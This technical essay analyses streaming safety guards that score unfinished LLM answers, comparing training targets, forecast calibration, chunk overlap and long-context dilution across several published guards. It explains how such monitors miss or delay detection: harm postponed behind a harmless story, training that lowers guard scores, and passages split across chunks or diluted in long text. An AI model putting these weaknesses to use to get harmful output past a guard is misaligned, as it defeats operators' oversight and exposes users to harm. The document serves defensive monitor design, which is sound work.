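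For one request about identity theft, the DeepSeek model complied almost fully (0.98 out of 1) when its reasoning began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" commit the crime. When the reasoning began by noting that someone was asking how to commit it, compliance was 0.00 in all 15 attempts. A small change of wording therefore produced a very large change in expected harm. Yamaguchi and colleagues picked the requests because they behaved this way, so the result shows that harm can be nearly settled very early, but not how often. These opening sentences were part of the reasoning, so for a guard that reads only the answer, most of the variance in harm may be resolved before the first token it sees. The guard still has to infer from the answer whether the model complied.

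In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) looked at the path between such jumps. They gave two small models 100 multiple-choice questions, then restarted each model from successive points in its reasoning (at every token, for one model) and sampled 200 continuations for each plausible next token. The distribution of final answers stayed flat or drifted slowly for long stretches, then shifted abruptly at a few "forking points", sometimes because of a single token. With only a few continuations per point, the distribution appeared to jump everywhere, mostly because of sampling noise.

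These were quiz answers, not harmful texts, and Bigelow and colleagues leave open whether open-ended writing behaves the same way. If it does, a guard could correctly forecast a low chance of harm right up to the token where the answer turns harmful, and nothing in the text would have allowed an earlier warning.

### A thousand answers

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers to a request and 100 of them end up harmful, so h₀ is 0.10. None becomes harmful before token 80. At token 50, an exact forecast gives 900 of the answers a 0.05 chance of ending up harmful and the other 100 a 0.55 chance. The average has to remain 0.10, and it does.

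| Forecast at token 50 | Answers | End harmful | Stay harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 55 | 45 |

At token 50, before any harm has appeared, a guard that stops every answer scored above 0.5 catches 55 harmful answers and makes 45 false stops. It misses the other 45 harmful answers for now. A perfect harm-so-far score is 0 for all 1,000 answers at this point, so a guard that uses it stops nothing. This guard never makes a false stop, and it will stop all 100 harmful answers once harm appears, but the user may already have read some of the harmful text by then.

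The initial variance of harm is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. By token 50, the forecast has moved down by 0.05 in nine-tenths of the answers and up by 0.45 in the rest, which makes the settled part

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.45² = 0.0225.

That is a quarter of the total. The other three-quarters depend on tokens that the model hasn't written yet.

This is why an unbiased forecast can miss individual answers. The forecast for the 900 is exactly right, since 45 of them do end badly, but it doesn't show which 45. As in the hotel example, more training wouldn't change that. The operator could catch all 45 by lowering the threshold below 0.05, but that would stop all 1,000 answers.

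The guard does get more chances to stop harmful answers. Suppose that by token 80 the forecast has risen to 0.56 for 50 of the remaining 900 answers and fallen to 0.02 for the other 850. The guard stops the 50, of which 28 would have been harmful and 22 harmless. In total, it has now stopped 83 harmful answers and 67 harmless ones, and 17 harmful answers are still running.

An exact forecast limits how many false stops the guard can make, even if it checks at every token. The limit comes from *Ville's inequality*, which applies to processes that never go below zero and don't rise on average. If such a process starts at 1, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) uses this to limit the false alarms of a monitor that checks repeatedly. Here, the forecast divided by its starting value of 0.10 starts at 1 and reaches 5 when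 the forecast reaches 0.5. The chance of that is at most 1/5, so on average at most 200 of the 1,000 answers ever reach 0.5, however often the guard checks.

All 100 harmful answers are among the answers that reach the threshold, because an exact forecast ends at 1 for each of them. That leaves at most 100 false stops. A guard that scored every token with an exact forecast would therefore stop every harmful answer at some point, but it would have no control over how soon. If an answer is harmful only because of a single word, the forecast may not cross the threshold until that word appears.

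Being unbiased is a much weaker property than being exact. A guard that scored every answer 0.10 from the first token to the last would be right on average and its score would never drift, but it would never stop anything.

### What it takes to postpone harm

Harm systematically escapes a partial score only if the score is too low on average when the judgement is made and predictably rises later. A score that gives the exact expected harm under the model generating the text doesn't do this. Harm can therefore be systematically postponed only if the score counts just the harm so far, the forecast of later harm is wrong, or optimisation has changed the generator.

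**A harm-so-far score.** In the example, the average harm-so-far score rises from 0 at token 50 to 0.10 at the end. It can't fall, because harm that has appeared can't disappear. This score is the closest equivalent in ordinary streaming to the old chess evaluation, which counted the trapped bishop at full value. A low score means that no harm has appeared yet, and an operator who reads it as a sign that the rest will be fine makes the same mistake as the chess program. This may do little damage if the guard keeps scoring to the end and the service can hold back the harmful part. It becomes a problem when the service treats an early pass as a judgement of the whole answer, or when the harmless-looking tokens already on the screen turn out to be half of something harmful.

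A guard whose forecasts are too low will regularly score text as safe before harm appears, even if nobody has tried to delay the harm. Suppose it gives the 900 answers a score of 0.01 instead of 0.05. That score implies that 9 of them will end badly, but 45 do. The average score over all 1,000 answers then rises from 0.064 at token 50 to 0.10 by the end.

Forecasts are easy to get wrong because they depend on the model that will write the rest. Mishra and colleagues put the same 6,000 requests to their seven models. Of the 509 requests that led at least one model to a harmful answer, only 18 did so with all seven. A guard that has learned how one model tends to continue may therefore forecast another model's continuations badly, and Kavumba and colleagues note that their own forecasts depend on which models supply the sample continuations. Schirmer and colleagues found that a monitor's performance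 was limited by the quality of the score it uses. Their monitors caught nearly all harmful answers when the score came from a guard trained for token-by-token detection on similar data, but less than 80% on a set of conversations in which people were trying to provoke harm when it came from Llama Guard, which Meta built for ordinary moderation.

Users who ask for a delay also exploit wrong forecasts. If someone requests a long harmless story followed by dangerous instructions, an exact forecast of harm that takes the request into account is high before the story begins, because the model is likely to comply, so the delay doesn't help the user. A guard that reads only the answer has to judge the story by what usually follows such stories, which is more story. Its forecast may be right on average over all its traffic and still be far too low for this user. The same is true of a guard that reads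 the request but has never processed one like it.

An operator can test for wrong forecasts without knowing the true probabilities. Wilkinson (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, explains that the test needs a collection of forecasts, because each one can only be compared with one outcome. The obvious check is whether about 5% of the answers scored at 0.05 end up harmful. Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, add that the total amount of movement in a series of forecasts can also reveal a fault. They applied their method to models that predict the winners of basketball games, where a forecast also has to change as the event unfolds.

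*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) gives a convenient form of this test. For a sound forecaster, the expected squared movement of a forecast equals the expected fall in uncertainty, where the uncertainty of a forecast *p* is *p*(1 − *p*). For the 900 answers from token 50 to the end, the correct score of 0.05 gives an uncertainty and an average squared movement of 0.0475. The wrong score of 0.01 gives an uncertainty of only 0.0099, but 45 answers jump from 0.01 to 1, so the average squared movement is about 0.049. That is about five times what it would be if the guard's confidence were justified. The test only works on answers that the guard didn't interrupt.

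**A changed generator.** A forecast that is exact for one model can be wrong once that model is retrained. Suppose a company trains its model until all 1,000 answers open in the way that used to earn a score of 0.05, but 100 of them still end harmful. The guard stops nothing at token 50. Its scores predict only 50 harmful answers, and the training has in effect hidden the 50 extra ones. This is another wrong forecast, but the guard may have passed every test on the old model, and the error is towards underestimating harm because the training rewarded low scores.

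Merely choosing among openings is less harmful if the forecast is exact. When the company picks the opening with the lowest score and lets the unchanged model write the rest, the score remains a correct forecast for that opening, because the proof conditions on the prefix and holds however it was chosen. But real guards make errors, and picking the lowest of many scores favours openings whose scores are too low. The chess program had the same problem when it compared its lines and chose the one whose score was wrong in its favour.

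## What are guards trained to predict from an unfinished answer?

A guard learns to score answers from labelled examples, so the labels largely determine whether it measures harm so far or predicts harm to come. Labelling the first 80 tokens of an answer is harder than labelling a finished one, which is straightforward when people agree about what is harmful. Developers have built guards on three kinds of label for unfinished answers. In the hotel's answer, the first 80 tokens could get a 0 because nothing private has appeared yet, a 1 because the next sentence discloses a telephone number, or 0.05 because one in twenty such answers goes on to disclose private details.

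### Why a guard trained on whole answers does badly on prefixes

One way around the problem is to train a guard on finished answers and then run it on every prefix as though the answer ended there. Li and colleagues name two open-source projects that do this, from ProtectAI and GuardrailsAI. To measure how much performance this loses, they trained four language models, with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to classify complete answers. They tested each model on complete answers and on growing prefixes. In the prefix test, the guard stopped the answer after a set number of alarms, which they chose using separate data.

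Li and colleagues report F1 scores. For harmful answers, F1 combines precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful answers that the guard flags, and is high only if both are high. They compute F1 separately for harmful and harmless answers and average the two. The last column of the table gives the results for their own guard, the Streaming Content Monitor, which they trained to judge prefixes.

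| Base model | Trained and tested on whole answers | Trained on whole answers, tested on prefixes | Streaming Content Monitor, tested on prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, 0.4 billion | 96.4 | 93.2 | not built |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

Li and colleagues' figures mostly show that guards trained on whole answers interrupt too many harmless ones when they judge prefixes. On prefixes, the largest of these guards caught 98.4% of harmful answers, up from 92.3% on whole answers, but it let only 63.2% of harmless answers run to the end, down from 93.3%. Li and colleagues argue instead that such guards stop harmful answers late, because they judge better with more text. This guard may have been late as well, but these scores don't record when it fired.

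Part of the reason is probably that the guard checks the answer after every token. A 120-token answer therefore gives it 120 chances to raise a false alarm, and harmless text later in the answer doesn't cancel an alarm. The other part is that a text cut off mid-sentence is unlike anything in the training data, so training didn't teach the guard to score it sensibly.

The 7-billion-parameter guard did worse than the 1.5-billion-parameter one even on whole answers, so its training may have gone wrong, and its 14-point drop may not be typical. But the smaller guard shows the same pattern, with its false stops rising from about 2% of harmless answers to about 21%.

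### Labels for single words

To train on prefixes, Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 requests and answers with a label for every word. They took answers from an existing collection and generated more with a model that had lost its safety training. A language model then labelled each sentence, and they kept only the answers whose sentence labels were consistent with the whole answer's label. In each harmful sentence, they marked nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and words like "the" and "of" as harmless.

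This is crude, and they say it can miss subtler kinds of harm. They had tried asking a strong model to pick out the harmful words, and looking for words that were much more likely under a model without safety training than under the same model with it. Neither method gave reasonable labels.

In the hotel's answer, "call" and the resident's name would count as harmful, but "on" would not, and neither would any word in the sixth sentence, which wishes the guest a pleasant stay. Because the label describes the current word rather than the prefix, a perfect score would fall back to 0 after the disclosure, so this guard has to count harmful tokens.

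The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has three parts:

L = α L_token + (1 − α) L_whole + β L_logic.

L_token compares the token scores with the word labels. L_whole trains a second scorer, which judges the complete answer from its last token and which the developers remove after training. Its purpose is to give the shared part of the network some knowledge of how answers turn out. L_logic ties the two scorers together:

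L_logic = −log(1 − c_whole + c_whole × c_max),

where c_whole is the second scorer's verdict and c_max is the highest score of any token. Suppose c_whole is 0.9 but no token scores above 0.2. The bracket comes to 0.28 and the penalty is 1.27. If one token reaches 0.95, the penalty is only 0.05. The formula hardly penalises the opposite conflict, a high token score in an answer that the second scorer thinks harmless, so the word labels have to prevent that.

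L_logic should therefore mainly reduce misses. In the largest model, removing it lowered the share of harmful answers that the guard caught from 97.2% to 92.4%. With all three parts, the Streaming Content Monitor came close to the guards that read whole answers, and at the largest size it beat them. Li and colleagues tested it on answers from FineHarm itself, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of harm.

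### One label for the whole answer

Anthropic's developers did without word labels. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model wrote the harmful and harmless training examples from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. Every prefix then received the label of the finished answer. If *y* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and pₜ is the guard's score after *t* tokens, the loss is

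L = λ L_next + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ).

L_next is the usual next-token prediction loss, which keeps the model from changing too much while it learns to classify. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −log pₜ if the answer is harmful and −log(1 − pₜ) if it is harmless, so a confident wrong score produces a large loss.

Under this target, all 120 tokens of the hotel's answer get the label 1, including the parade and the food stalls. This is the labelling that Kavumba and colleagues reject because of ordinary openings like "The". Their objection is too strong as it stands, because the guard also trains on harmless answers with similar openings. Suppose that twenty training answers share the hotel's first four sentences and one of them discloses private details. The prefix then has the label 1 once and 0 nineteen times, and the average loss for a score *p* is

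−0.05 log p − 0.95 log(1 − p).

When every prefix is labelled with the final outcome of its answer, the best score for a prefix is the share of training answers beginning with it that end harmful. If 5% of them do, the best score is *p* = 0.05. This labelling therefore trains the guard to forecast how an answer will end, with each training answer serving as one sampled continuation.

In practice, hardly any two training answers share their first 80 tokens. The parade answer appears only once, labelled 1, so the guard has to average over similar answers. A large model can also memorise individual cases. The mix of training data can also distort the scores. If half the training answers with such an opening were harmful, the guard would learn a score of 0.5 for a prefix that leads to a harmful answer one time in twenty at the hotel. A higher threshold can correct for this if scores are inflated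 by about the same amount across topics, but not if the inflation varies.

Sharma and colleagues change the target gradually during training. They replace pₜ with a blend of the current score sₜ and the highest score so far:

pₜ = (1 − ω) sₜ + ω max(s₁, …, sₜ).

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through. A service can't undo stopping an answer, and the loss reflects this by using the maximum score so far. Suppose the first three scores of a harmless answer are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2. The third token's loss is 0.22 when calculated from its own score, but 0.92 when calculated from the maximum. Every later token's loss is also at least 0.92, because the maximum can't fall below 0.6.

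Sharma and colleagues found that this improved performance. Starting with the maximum could make training unstable, since only the highest-scoring token would then be corrected. The change probably also makes the guard more cautious about raising its score than an exact forecast would be. Even an exact forecast sometimes rises during answers that turn out harmless, and this loss penalizes each such rise until the end of the answer.

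### Marking where the harm begins

A developer who wants a guard to score the harm so far needs to know where in the answer the harm begins. Qwen3Guard-Stream and HaloGuard 2.0 both use labels that mark this onset, but their developers get the labels in very different ways.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by the team behind the Qwen models, describes a search through the prefixes of each answer already labelled unsafe:

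1. Several language models write continuations of the prefix.
2. A guard that reads complete texts judges each result. The prefix stays in consideration if at least 85% of the results are unsafe or "controversial", the team's word for text whose harmfulness depends on the context.
3. A large language model reads the prefix alone, with instructions not to guess what follows, and decides whether it is already unsafe.

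The first token that passes both tests becomes the onset. That token and all later ones receive the answer's label, and all earlier tokens count as safe. The team chose 85% because it agreed well with human labels in a pilot experiment. They added the third step because language models sometimes produce harmful text even after an innocent prefix, so rollouts alone would overstate the risk.

If later text can't undo harm, a prefix that already contains harm should pass the 85% test, so the judge in the third step mostly determines where the onset is marked. The label therefore measures harm already in the prefix, even though the method samples continuations as a forecast does.

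At token 80 of the hotel's answer, only 5% of the continuations disclose anything, so the prefix fails the second step. Suppose the fifth sentence begins by offering the organiser's home number. By token 88, nearly every continuation supplies the digits, so the prefix passes the second step, but the judge still finds nothing private in it. The prefix meets both tests only when the digits start to appear, say at token 90, so the label turns unsafe nine tokens after the sentence begins.

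For each token, Qwen3Guard-Stream predicts a level of risk and a category of harm, such as violence or personal information. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the training loss averages the errors in both predictions over the whole answer, but it leaves out the category error for tokens whose correct label is "safe".

Lenin and colleagues located where the harm began in each unsafe answer in HaloGuard 2.0's first training set by having a judge quote the earliest harmful passage. Of 144,721 unsafe answers, only 2.2% contained any safe text before the harm, because the models that wrote them usually began to comply immediately. A guard can do well on such data by looking at the request and ignoring the answer. A test with matched safe and unsafe answers to the same request showed that their guard had largely learned to do this.

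For a second training set, Lenin and colleagues had a generator write a safe opening, such as a caveat or a refusal, and then a harmful continuation as a separate piece, so they knew exactly where the harm began. About half of the unsafe answers in this set turn harmful partway through. Each safe answer has an unsafe twin that responds to the same request in similar words, and the same generator writes both so that the guard can't tell them apart by style. The team had first tried relabelling 19,033 borderline answers as safe, without adding unsafe twins. False positives halved, but the share of harmful answers the guard caught fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because it treated whole topics as safe.

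With the onset at token *o*, the label is 0 before *o* and 1 from *o* onwards. The loss is a weighted average,

L = Σₜ wₜ CE(yₜ, pₜ) / Σₜ wₜ,

where CE is again cross-entropy. The weight wₜ is 1 for most tokens and λ for those within 16 tokens of the onset. In the first training set λ is 5, and in the second it is 3. Answers that are harmful from the start have no such transition, so all their tokens count equally.

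The fifth sentence of the hotel's answer starts at token 81, so tokens 65 to 97 get the extra weight. With λ at 3, these 33 tokens make up 53% of the total weight, compared with 28% if every token counted equally. A guard that starts to score the answer as unsafe at token 78 correctly predicts what comes next, but the loss treats this as an error and triples its weight.

The labels just after the onset are also hard to learn. Token 81 might be "You", and the harmless version about the tourist office could begin with the same word. As with any shared prefix, the best score at that point is the share of sentences beginning that way that turn out harmful. Training on onsets therefore still requires foresight, but only for the few tokens before a harmful sentence becomes recognizable as harmful.

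Lenin and colleagues trained a new guard on the second set, then averaged its parameters with the original's. Mean F1 across six English test sets rose from 72.8 to 83.6. The averaging was essential to the gain, since the new guard alone had scored lower than the original in an earlier round.

### The average over sampled continuations

StreamGuard learns from the expected harm of a prefix, which Kavumba and colleagues estimate by sampling. For a given prefix, four models each write four continuations: two versions of Llama 3 and two of Qwen2.5, one small and one large in each case. A guard from the Qwen3Guard family scores the 16 completed answers, and the target for the prefix is their mean:

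v̂ₜ = (1/16) Σₘ Harm(prefix + continuation m).

The last token has no continuation to sample, so it gets the label of the full answer. The loss is binary cross-entropy with the target v̂ₜ in place of the usual 0 or 1 label, and it is smallest when the guard's score equals v̂ₜ.

The mean of 16 rollouts estimates the same kind of quantity as Constitutional Classifiers' labels, with less noise. At token 80 of the hotel's answer, the correct forecast is 0.05. A single final label is either 0 or 1, so its root-mean-square error is about 0.22, compared with about 0.05 for the mean. The mean is still a rough target, since in 44% of cases none of the 16 continuations discloses anything and the target is 0. But the errors go in both directions and should largely cancel over many prefixes.

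Labelling all 120 prefixes of the hotel's answer requires generating nearly 2,000 continuations. Kavumba and colleagues reduce this number by sampling only for unsafe requests, since only those have unsafe answers in their data. They also found that they could skip most positions. A guard with targets at only about every eighth token did as well overall as one with dense targets near the start, so about 240 continuations would be enough for an answer of this length.

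They say another advantage is that their targets belong to a stretch of text rather than a numbered token, since different models split text into tokens differently. They reused the targets to train guards based on Google's Gemma models without much loss. But onset labels can have the same advantage if they are stored as character positions, as Lenin and colleagues do.

The table gives the labels for the hotel's answer under each target, assuming that 1% of answers to this request disclose private details and that the risk rises to 5% once the answer mentions the choir's organiser.

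| Guard | Sentences 1–4 | Sentence 5, with the private details | Sentence 6, the good wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | 0 | 1 for nouns, verbs and adjectives, 0 for other words | 0 |
| Constitutional Classifiers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Safe | Safe until the digits appear, then unsafe | Unsafe |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| StreamGuard | About 0.01, then about 0.05 | Rises to about 1 | About 1 |

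The harmless answer, which gives the tourist office's number, starts with the same four sentences. Constitutional Classifiers labels them 0 here, so the same text has opposite labels in the two answers, and the guard has to learn the average from these conflicting labels. StreamGuard's target at the end of the fourth sentence is again about 0.05, because the rollouts depend only on the prefix. The other three guards label the shared sentences safe in both answers.

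### Letting the harmful part count most

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of Anthropic's guards that keeps the single label for the whole exchange but changes how much each token counts. It uses a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a logit, a score with no upper or lower limit. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, 3 to about 0.95 and −3 to about 0.05.

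The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model takes 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard with four billion parameters.

They make two changes to the training. The first is to average the logit over the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

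A single odd token can then no longer trigger a stop. In use, a running average that favours recent tokens replaces this, because it requires storing only one number.

The second change is to weight the loss at each token by how harmful the probe thinks the text is:

L = Σₜ wₜ BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ).

The function σ turns a logit into a probability. The full formula also divides each logit in the weights by a constant, which is set to 1.

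To explain why, Cunningham and colleagues imagine two answers with the same harmless opening, only one of which later turns harmful. With the ordinary loss, the final labels push the score for the shared opening to 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. They want the probe to be able to score the opening as harmless without a penalty.

Suppose the probe gives the first 80 tokens of the hotel's answer a logit of −3 and the other 40 a logit of 3. This ignores the few tokens over which the smoothed score would climb. The final label is 1, so each of the first 80 tokens has a loss of 3.05 and each of the others a loss of 0.05. If all the tokens count equally, the average loss is 2.05, and training will push up the scores for the parade and the food stalls. With the new weights, each later token counts about 400 times as much as an earlier one. The first 80 tokens together have half a percent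 of the weight, so the loss falls to 0.06 and training will do very little to raise their scores.

The same weights also penalize false alarms heavily. Suppose a guard assigns a logit of 3 to ten tokens of a harmless 120-token answer and −3 to the rest. The loss is 0.30 if all tokens are weighted equally, but the new loss is 2.97 because nearly all the weight goes to the ten wrongly flagged tokens. This weighting suits a guard that can end an answer with a single alarm.

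The result is close to a harm-so-far score, although nobody has marked where the harm begins. The guard has to learn from the final labels which part of a harmful answer shows that it is harmful. If half of all answers with a certain opening turned harmful, a pure forecast for that opening would be 0.5, and Kavumba and colleagues would want their guard to learn it. Cunningham and colleagues treat the same 0.5 as a mistake. This makes sense in a service where real harm is rare, because the 0.5 may reflect the share of harmful answers in the training data rather than in real traffic. But they also lose some early warning when an innocent-looking opening really does lead to harm half the time.

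Smoothing adds a little more delay. If the unsmoothed logit jumps from −3 to 3 at the onset, the 16-token average does not rise above 0 until the ninth harmful token. A service that shows each token immediately would display all nine, even though the probe detected the harm at the first.

In tests on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons information, each change reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it anywhere in the exchange. The result supports using the method to catch harmful exchanges, but doesn't show whether the probe does better at catching harm that starts late, or how soon it flags an attack.

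Other guards also read a model's internal activations. Kavumba and colleagues mention ShieldHead, which attaches a small classifier to the activations, and Kelp, which follows them during generation and models how the risk develops. Such guards are fast, and the activations can reflect how this particular model is likely to continue, which an outside guard has to infer from the text. The activations can't reveal which token will be sampled next, because the model computes them from the request and the text so far. Such a guard also works only with the model it was trained on, and the developer may have to retrain it whenever that model changes.

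### Does forecasting stop more answers in time?

Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream on 813 harmful answers. They counted a stop as on time if it came by the end of the first sentence that people had marked as unsafe. They also measured false positives on harmless answers that share a lot of vocabulary with harmful ones. Both guards had 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard-Stream ran in its strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe.

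| Guard | On time | Late | Missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

StreamGuard stopped about 22 more of the 813 answers on time, with almost the same false positive rate. The smallest StreamGuard, with 1 billion parameters, stopped more answers on time than the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream, with 0.6 billion (92.9% against 88.3%), and had a lower false positive rate (6.3% against 7.1%). Among the middle sizes, StreamGuard with 3 billion parameters stopped more answers on time than Qwen3Guard-Stream with 4 billion (92.4% against 91.0%), but had a higher false positive rate (6.0% against 4.9%).

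It is hard to say how much of the difference comes from forecasting, because the two guards also have different base models and training data. Every answer in the timing test is harmful, so a guard that flags every answer at the first word always counts as on time, and only the separate test on harmless answers measures its false alarms. In most of the 813 answers, the harm is already in the first sentence, which leaves little to forecast. A Qwen3Guard model supplied the verdicts behind both sets of labels, so both guards may miss the same kinds of harm.

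A better test of the target changes only the target. Kavumba and colleagues retrained StreamGuard twice, replacing the mean of the 16 rollout scores first with the highest score and then with the lowest. The middle columns of the table show how each choice changes the target, assuming that each rollout is either harmful or harmless.

| Target | If 5% of continuations are harmful | If 90% are harmful | On time | Missed | False positives |
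|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 1 in 56% of cases | Almost always 1 | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Mean score | 0.05 on average | 0.90 on average | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Lowest score | Almost always 0 | 1 in 19% of cases | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

Training on the highest score teaches the guard to react when harm is merely possible. More than half of the time, the hotel's prefix would get the label 1 at token 80. This target also depends on how many rollouts the developer runs, since a larger sample is more likely to include at least one bad ending. Training on the lowest score teaches the guard to wait until harm is practically certain. On this test, on-time stops fell by ten percentage points, while false positives fell by only 0.4, which is within the variation between training runs.

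The three versions were not tuned to the same false positive rate, so a different threshold might have narrowed the gap. But the version using the mean score also had the best overall F1 for judging answers, at 81.9, compared with 79.0 for the one using the highest score and 80.9 for the one using the lowest.

### Whose continuations the guard forecasts

Forecasting how an answer will end requires assuming which model writes the rest. Kavumba and colleagues use a mixture of models, each contributing a fixed share of the rollouts. They warn against using models that turn every opening into something harmful or that refuse so often that the risk disappears from the training targets.

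The choice of rollout model matters more than the difference between StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream. StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of the harmful answers on time when its rollouts came only from the small Llama 3 model. With rollouts only from the small Qwen2.5 model, it stopped 85.9%, fewer than Qwen3Guard-Stream did. A plausible explanation is that the Qwen model more often continued doubtful openings harmlessly, so the guard learned that such openings were fairly safe. The Llama version raised more false alarms, 5.2% against 4.4%, though its results varied a good deal between training runs. Kavumba and colleagues chose a mixture of four models because it had a better overall F1 than either single-model version.

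Suppose the mixture discloses private details in 5% of continuations of the hotel's prefix, but the hotel's own model does so in 25%. A guard that has learned its target perfectly gives a score of 0.05, a fifth of the correct value. If the hotel's model discloses them in only 0.5% of continuations, the same score is ten times too high. A mixture makes extreme errors less likely, but its average may not match any single model's rate. An equal mixture of two models with rates of 2% and 40%, for example, has a rate of 21%.

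Kavumba and colleagues call StreamGuard "model-agnostic" because it reads only text and doesn't need the guarded model's internal states. It is therefore easy to install in front of any model, but its forecasts still describe the behavior of the models that wrote the rollouts. The experiments with Gemma changed the model the guard was built on but did not change the model whose answers it had to forecast.

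The mismatch matters most early in an answer. Once the telephone number is on the screen, every rollout gets a harmful verdict, whichever model writes the sixth sentence. Before the fifth sentence, the score depends almost entirely on what the model completing the answer would write, and this is also where a forecast is supposed to be better than a harm-so-far score. An operator who wants to rely on early forecasts could sample the rollouts from the model that the guard will protect. The method allows this, and with targets at every eighth token it takes a moderate amount of compute. But the operator would have to check the forecasts after every update to the model, and generate new rollouts if its behavior had changed.

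## How much of the answer must a guard have in view?

A guard can't read text that the model hasn't written yet, and forecasts only partly make up for that. It can also miss harm in text that already exists, either because the text has dropped out of its evaluation window (the stretch it reads when it gives a verdict) or because it never computes a score at that point. The service has all of the existing text, so this second limit depends on design and cost.

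### Chunks and overlap

The usual remedy for harmful passages that cross a boundary between chunks is overlap, where each check also rereads the end of the previous chunk. Suppose the window is *W* tokens long and moves forward *S* tokens between checks. Windows then start at tokens 1, *S* + 1, 2*S* + 1 and so on. The longest passage that always fits inside some window follows in three steps:

1. The last window to start at or before the passage's first token starts at most *S* − 1 tokens before it.
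2. In the worst case, *S* − 1 tokens of that window come before the passage, which leaves room for *W* − *S* + 1.
3. No other window does better, because earlier ones end sooner and later ones start after the passage has begun.

The guaranteed length is therefore *W* − *S* + 1 tokens, or one more than the overlap. A longer passage of *L* tokens can still fit, but only from (*W* − *L* + 1)/*S* of the possible starting positions, and a passage longer than *W* never fits.

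NVIDIA's default is 200-token chunks with 50 tokens of context, and its documentation shows that the context is added to the 200 tokens rather than counted within them. The first check covers tokens 1 to 200 and the second covers tokens 151 to 400. So *W* is 250, *S* is 200, and any passage of up to 51 tokens, or about two and a half of the hotel's 20-token sentences, appears whole in some window. A passage of 100 tokens fits from 151 of the 200 possible starting positions, or about three-quarters of the time.

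The same arithmetic applies to the other two sample configurations in NVIDIA's documentation.

| Configuration | New tokens per check | Earlier tokens reread | Longest passage always seen whole | Tokens read per token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low latency | 50 | 20 | 21 | 1.4 |
| Default | 200 | 50 | 51 | 1.25 |
| Safety first | 300 | 75 | 76 | 1.25 |

NVIDIA warns that chunks of 128 tokens risk missing violations that cross chunks, and says that 200 to 256 tokens give the guard better context. With 50 tokens of overlap, the longest passage the guard is guaranteed to see whole is 51 tokens at all of these sizes. Larger chunks only reduce how often a boundary cuts a longer passage. A 100-token passage gets cut about 38% of the time with 128-token chunks and 19% with 256-token chunks. Raising the guarantee requires more overlap. A guard that moves 200 tokens at a time would have to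 read almost every token twice to be sure of seeing any 200-token passage whole.

The end of an answer rarely fills a complete chunk. According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.rails.llm.buffer*, a reference page for the software that forms the chunks, the toolkit also passes on whatever remains when the stream ends, so the last few sentences are checked too.

Overlap helps the guard detect harm, but it can't take back text the user already has. When the hotel's disclosure runs from token 91 to token 110, the guard in the low-latency settings gets the whole sentence at its third check, which starts at token 81. By then the guest may already have the first ten tokens of the disclosure, even if the service holds back each chunk until it passes.

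Seeing every short passage whole is also not always enough, because harm can be spread over passages that each look harmless alone.

### When more text makes the guard worse

Giving the guard the whole prefix every time can fail badly on long texts, as Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) found in *LongGuard*. They placed short texts with known labels inside neutral Wikipedia passages and tested 15 guards on them. The guards caught about three-quarters of the harmful texts when the total length was 256 words, but only about a quarter at 32,768 words. The guards passed harmless texts about as often at both lengths.

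Most of this loss came from dilution. When Chen and colleagues filled the same length with copies of the harmful text instead of Wikipedia text, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. They also measured attention, the weights that set how much each earlier token contributes to the model's computation. In the six guards they examined, attention from the verdict to the harmful text fell by a factor of three to five between the shortest and longest inputs.

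For answers of ordinary length, the effect depends a lot on the guard. The largest Qwen3Guard-Stream, in strict mode, caught 85% of harmful texts at 256 words and 80% at 1,024, but only 18% at the longest length. Llama Guard 3 dropped from 66% to 38% by 1,024 words. A streaming guard that latches its verdict should be affected less than these figures suggest, because harmless text after the harm can't change an earlier score, though harmless text before it can still dilute the harm.

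Chen and colleagues then went back to chunks. Their guards first checked the whole text. If it passed, they could check it again in pieces of 64 to 512 words, depending on the text's length, and flag it if any piece looked harmful. Across six guards and five sets of long texts, the average score rose from 62 to 84 out of 100. Guards that already handled long texts well gained almost nothing, and the second check requires more computation.

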